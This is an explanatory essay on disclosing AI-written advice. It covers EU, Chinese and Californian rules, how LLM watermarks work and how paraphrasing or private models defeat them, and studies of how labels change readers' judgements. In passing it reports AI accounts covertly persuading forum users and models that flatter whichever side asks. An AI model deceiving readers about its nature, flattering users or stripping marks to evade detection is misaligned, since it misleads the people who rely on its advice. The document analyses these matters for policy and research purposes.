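| California: companion chatbots | If it is a companion and could mislead | No | No |
| California: AI Transparency Act | No | No | No |
| China: labelling measures | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone posts it online |

China's rule on suspected AI content comes closest to giving writing style a legal role. The measures do not define the "other traces" of AI generation, so a platform could look for technical traces rather than style. If it relied on style, it would publicly label some human-written posts as suspected AI content.

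### When a machine is supposed to be obvious

Under Article 50, a provider need not announce that a chatbot is an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A company might argue that its chatbot's hedged, orderly style makes this obvious. The argument has some basis, since the European Commission lists "writing or speech patterns" among the relevant factors.

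The Commission reads the exception narrowly, however. It applies only if an average member of the system's likely audience would have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with AI. People may know that chatbots exist without recognising that they are talking to one. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to the public, including children or people with little experience of AI who would find its nature less obvious. The Commission's examples of obvious cases include coding assistants available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in single-player games, both of which users can recognise as machines from the setting before seeing any output.

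Style would probably fail the test even with ordinary adults. Almost nobody in the study by Aharoni and colleagues suspected a machine unprompted, and r/ChangeMyView's users argued with the Zurich accounts for four months. Neither group was using a chat window, which would have helped them recognize a machine, so both are a fair test of style alone.

Suppose "almost no doubt" means a 95 per cent chance that the writer is a machine, and a reader starts out thinking a person and a machine equally likely. The style would then have to be 19 times as common in machine replies as in human ones. In Cheng and colleagues' data, avoiding direct guidance was four times as common, which makes the chance of a machine 80 per cent. If a reply also offers emotional validation, the chance rises to about 93 per cent, but only if the two habits are independent, which is unlikely. On a forum where machines write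 one reply in 20, the style would have to be 361 times as common to reach 95 per cent.

Some readers could meet the standard. The experienced readers tested by Russell and colleagues flagged machine-written articles about 31 times as often as human-written ones. But these readers regularly edited or wrote with language models, and the legal standard is based on an average person.

If the exception depended on style, a company could also lose it with the next model update. OpenAI's models, for example, went from heavy to light use of em dashes within about a year. California's companion chatbot law is more open to the argument because it requires companies to notify adults only if a reasonable person could be misled. A company could claim that nobody would mistake its stilted chatbot for a human, although the evidence on unprompted readers counts against this too.

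### Watermarks and accidental fingerprints

A watermark is a statistical mark that a company deliberately adds to text while a model generates it. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed dividing the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model chooses each word, then making the green words somewhat more likely. A secret key and the preceding word determine the division. Because the division keeps changing, no word is always green, and readers don't notice the watermark.

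Suppose the four most likely next words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the second and third are green. If the program triples the weight of green words, the weights become 1/2, 3/4, 3/8 and 1/8. The chance of a green word rises from 37.5 to 64 per cent. Averaged over all six ways of choosing two green words from the four, the chance rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

Anyone with the key can count the green words in a text. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a text of n words without a watermark should contain about n/2 of them, and the evidence for a watermark is

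z = (green words − n/2) / (√n / 2)

An unmarked reply of 85 words would average 42.5 green words, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Suppose only 70 per cent of the words in a marked reply are green, because the model sometimes has no good alternative to a red word. A marked reply of the same length would then average 59.5. A detector that flagged every reply with at least 57 green words would wrongly flag about one human reply in 1,000 and catch about three-quarters of the marked ones.

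On the forum with 500 machine replies among 10,000, that means catching about 380 of the machine replies if they all carried the watermark. The style judge discussed earlier caught 10, with the same false positive rate and texts of the same length.

A watermark is also fairer than a stylistic fingerprint, because its false positive rate doesn't depend on who the writer is or how she learned English. A counsellor may write exactly like a chatbot, but without the key, about half of her words will be green, like anybody else's. The detector must not count repeated phrases as new evidence, however, and it must exclude passages quoted from a marked text.

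A watermark works only if someone adds it and nobody removes it. A persuader who runs an open model privately can switch it off. Rewriting also damages it, because each word's colour depends on the word before, so changing one word disturbs two positions. If a paraphrase left only a quarter of the neighbouring pairs intact, about 55 per cent of the words would be green, or 47 out of 85, which is well within the normal range for a person. A fingerprint doesn't require the company's cooperation, and StyleDetect still worked after several attempts to disguise the text, but its mistakes affect some human writers more than others.

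The EU requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026, helps companies show that they comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the code's approach as multi-layered, with digitally signed metadata as one layer. Metadata is stored alongside a text, so it normally disappears when someone pastes the words into a comment box. A watermark in the wording would be much more useful on a forum.

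The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply. Article 50 doesn't require the mark itself to be visible, so the woman would find even a perfect mark only if she ran the reply through a detector or Reddit did so for her.

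### What labels do to readers

Meincke and colleagues tested how a visible label affects readers' judgement of moral advice. They gave 642 people five dilemmas each from The Ethicist. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. This group chose the human 72.6 per cent of the time. The other two groups read replies by Kwame Anthony Appiah and GPT-4 and said which was more useful. Participants chose Appiah's reply 53.2 per cent of the time when they knew who had written each one, and 46.3 per cent when they did not. The researchers had given GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so the two should have sounded more alike than usual.

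The fall from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent may partly reflect people warming to machine advice once they read it, but the question also changed. Someone can want a human adviser and still find the machine's reply more useful. Only the comparison between shown and hidden sources isolates the effect of the label, which was 6.9 percentage points.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, participants who had read the AI's advice favoured it less than other participants did before seeing any. These dilemmas, such as one about moving unattended beach gear, were less emotional, and Appiah gave clear directions in them while GPT-4 was more abstract. Meincke and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, so it is at most a hint that a model's reluctance to give a verdict can make readers favour it less, even when they don't object to machines.

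Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, showed all participants the same dating advice from ChatGPT, but told some that ChatGPT had written it and others that another online worker had. Participants who saw the ChatGPT label rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less willing to recommend it. The differences ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations and were largest for authenticity.

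The text was identical, so style cannot explain the result. But the study used only one piece of advice, and the request for it included the word "authentic", which may have drawn attention to authenticity. The advice was also about dating, the topic on which people in an earlier survey by Osborne and Bailey most strongly preferred human advice, so the label may matter less for other topics.

The label also affected how participants compared the advice with their own. When they knew that ChatGPT had written it, they rated it about as effective as their own. In a separate study, participants who thought a person had written it rated it more effective than their own. The penalty can vary, since people who had to write their own advice first rated the quality of ChatGPT's labelled advice slightly higher than people who read ChatGPT's first.

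Labels seem to affect persuasion much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans machine-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95 per cent of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved or how accurate the messages seemed.

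The topics were political, and "expert AI model" is a more flattering label than "AI-generated". But in the experiments on moral questions by Leib and colleagues and by Krügel and colleagues, naming the machine as the source also had no clear effect.

A label may therefore lower people's opinion of advice without making them much less likely to follow it. This could happen if readers judge the adviser when rating the advice but respond to the argument when making up their own minds. The experiments used different texts and measures, so this explanation is only a guess. Researchers could test it by having people read the same moral advice with and without a label, then measuring both their ratings and their changes of judgement.

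### The case for disclosure and its limits

Disclosure can be worth having even if it doesn't make advice less persuasive, because people have an interest in knowing who or what is advising them. The invented columnist's reply to the woman mentions a secret once kept for a sister and a year spent dreading the phone. If a model wrote it, neither happened. Readers who know this can ignore the story and judge the argument by itself, but otherwise they will credit the advice with experience that nobody had. This seems the strongest reason for disclosure in moral matters, where people often trust advisers for what they have lived through.

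Supporters also hope that labels will help people trust machine advice as much as it deserves. The experiments offer limited support for this hope. In a pilot study by Meincke and colleagues, participants who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. The participants included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, though only 17 of them. If the advice is equally good, readers who rate it lower because of a label are trusting it too little.

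But a reader can have good reasons for caution that aren't visible in a single reply. Cheng and colleagues found that models often told whichever side was asking that they were not in the wrong. If the woman knew the reply came from a model, she could check for this by describing the dispute to a chatbot from her brother's point of view. She won't learn to do this from a bare label. A notice that explained the tendency might help more, but it would need testing.

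Labels help accountability less than they seem to, because a label shows that a machine produced a text but not who asked for it or why. To protect personal data, the European Commission advises against processing information about a text's creator for marking and detection. This is reasonable, since people may want a chatbot's help with a private problem, but it means a mark cannot show whether a text came from a kind stranger or a campaigner. Readers would learn more if AI agents disclosed whom they act for, as the Commission also advises, but that advice applies only to systems that contact people themselves.

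Critics of disclosure can point out that it penalises honesty, because readers rate the same words lower when someone admits to using a model than when they keep quiet. In the EU, Article 50 doesn't require a private individual who posts advice to disclose that they used one. One remedy is to make companies responsible for disclosure, as Article 50 mostly does, so that it doesn't depend on a user's honesty. This works well inside a chatbot but badly once a person copies the answer elsewhere.

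Labels could even help people who post machine-written replies without disclosing it. Suppose machines write 500 of a forum's 10,000 replies, and the people behind 400 of them add a label. Of the 9,600 replies without one, 100 are machine-written. An unlabelled reply would then have about a 1 per cent chance of coming from a machine, compared with 5 per cent when nobody used labels, so readers would trust the undisclosed replies more than before. This is a reason to combine disclosure with other checks. The 400 labels are still useful, because they give readers information they would otherwise lack.

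Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider the advice before revealing its source, which would protect good advice from prejudice. They acknowledge that this risks manipulation. It would also usually be unlawful for a chatbot in the EU, because users must be told that they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. People who learned the source only after changing their minds might reasonably feel tricked. Evidence that opinions shift regardless of labels also suggests that the delay would achieve little.

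### Keeping a recognisable voice on purpose

If labels get lost when people copy text, developers could make the text itself sound like a machine. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed something similar for speech in 2025. They suggested passing AI voices through a ring modulator, a simple audio effect long used for robots in films and television, so that listeners would know at once that they were hearing an AI.

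A written equivalent would survive copying, and readers could spot it without a key or special software. If the company chose a feature that people almost never use, far fewer counsellors would be wrongly accused of using AI than if readers relied on hedging or balance. It would also be more honest than an accidental fingerprint, because the company could tell everyone what to look for.

But written style is easier to change than a processed voice. A user can ask another model to rewrite the reply, and readers in the study by Garcia and colleagues were less accurate after a model had rewritten text to imitate a few human examples. Privately run models need not have the distinctive style at all. People may also pick up the style themselves, as podcasters did with the word "meticulous". It would then become a less reliable sign of AI writing each year, unless developers kept changing it and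 readers kept relearning it.

Developers also have little reason to adopt a recognisable voice on their own. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec tells models to adapt their style to what people prefer, and many users want help with writing that sounds like their own. Hedging would be a particularly bad way to make a voice recognisable, since it would make the advice less useful in order to reveal its source.

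The proposal makes most sense within a conversation, where the company controls every word and a listener or a child may miss a written notice. Even there, it could only supplement a plain statement. The European Commission says that distinctive tones can help people recognise a voice system but are not enough on their own, and a peculiar prose style would be harder to interpret than a tone. On the forum, the woman would learn more from the sentence "An AI wrote this" than from any writing style, but the stranger could easily delete that sentence.
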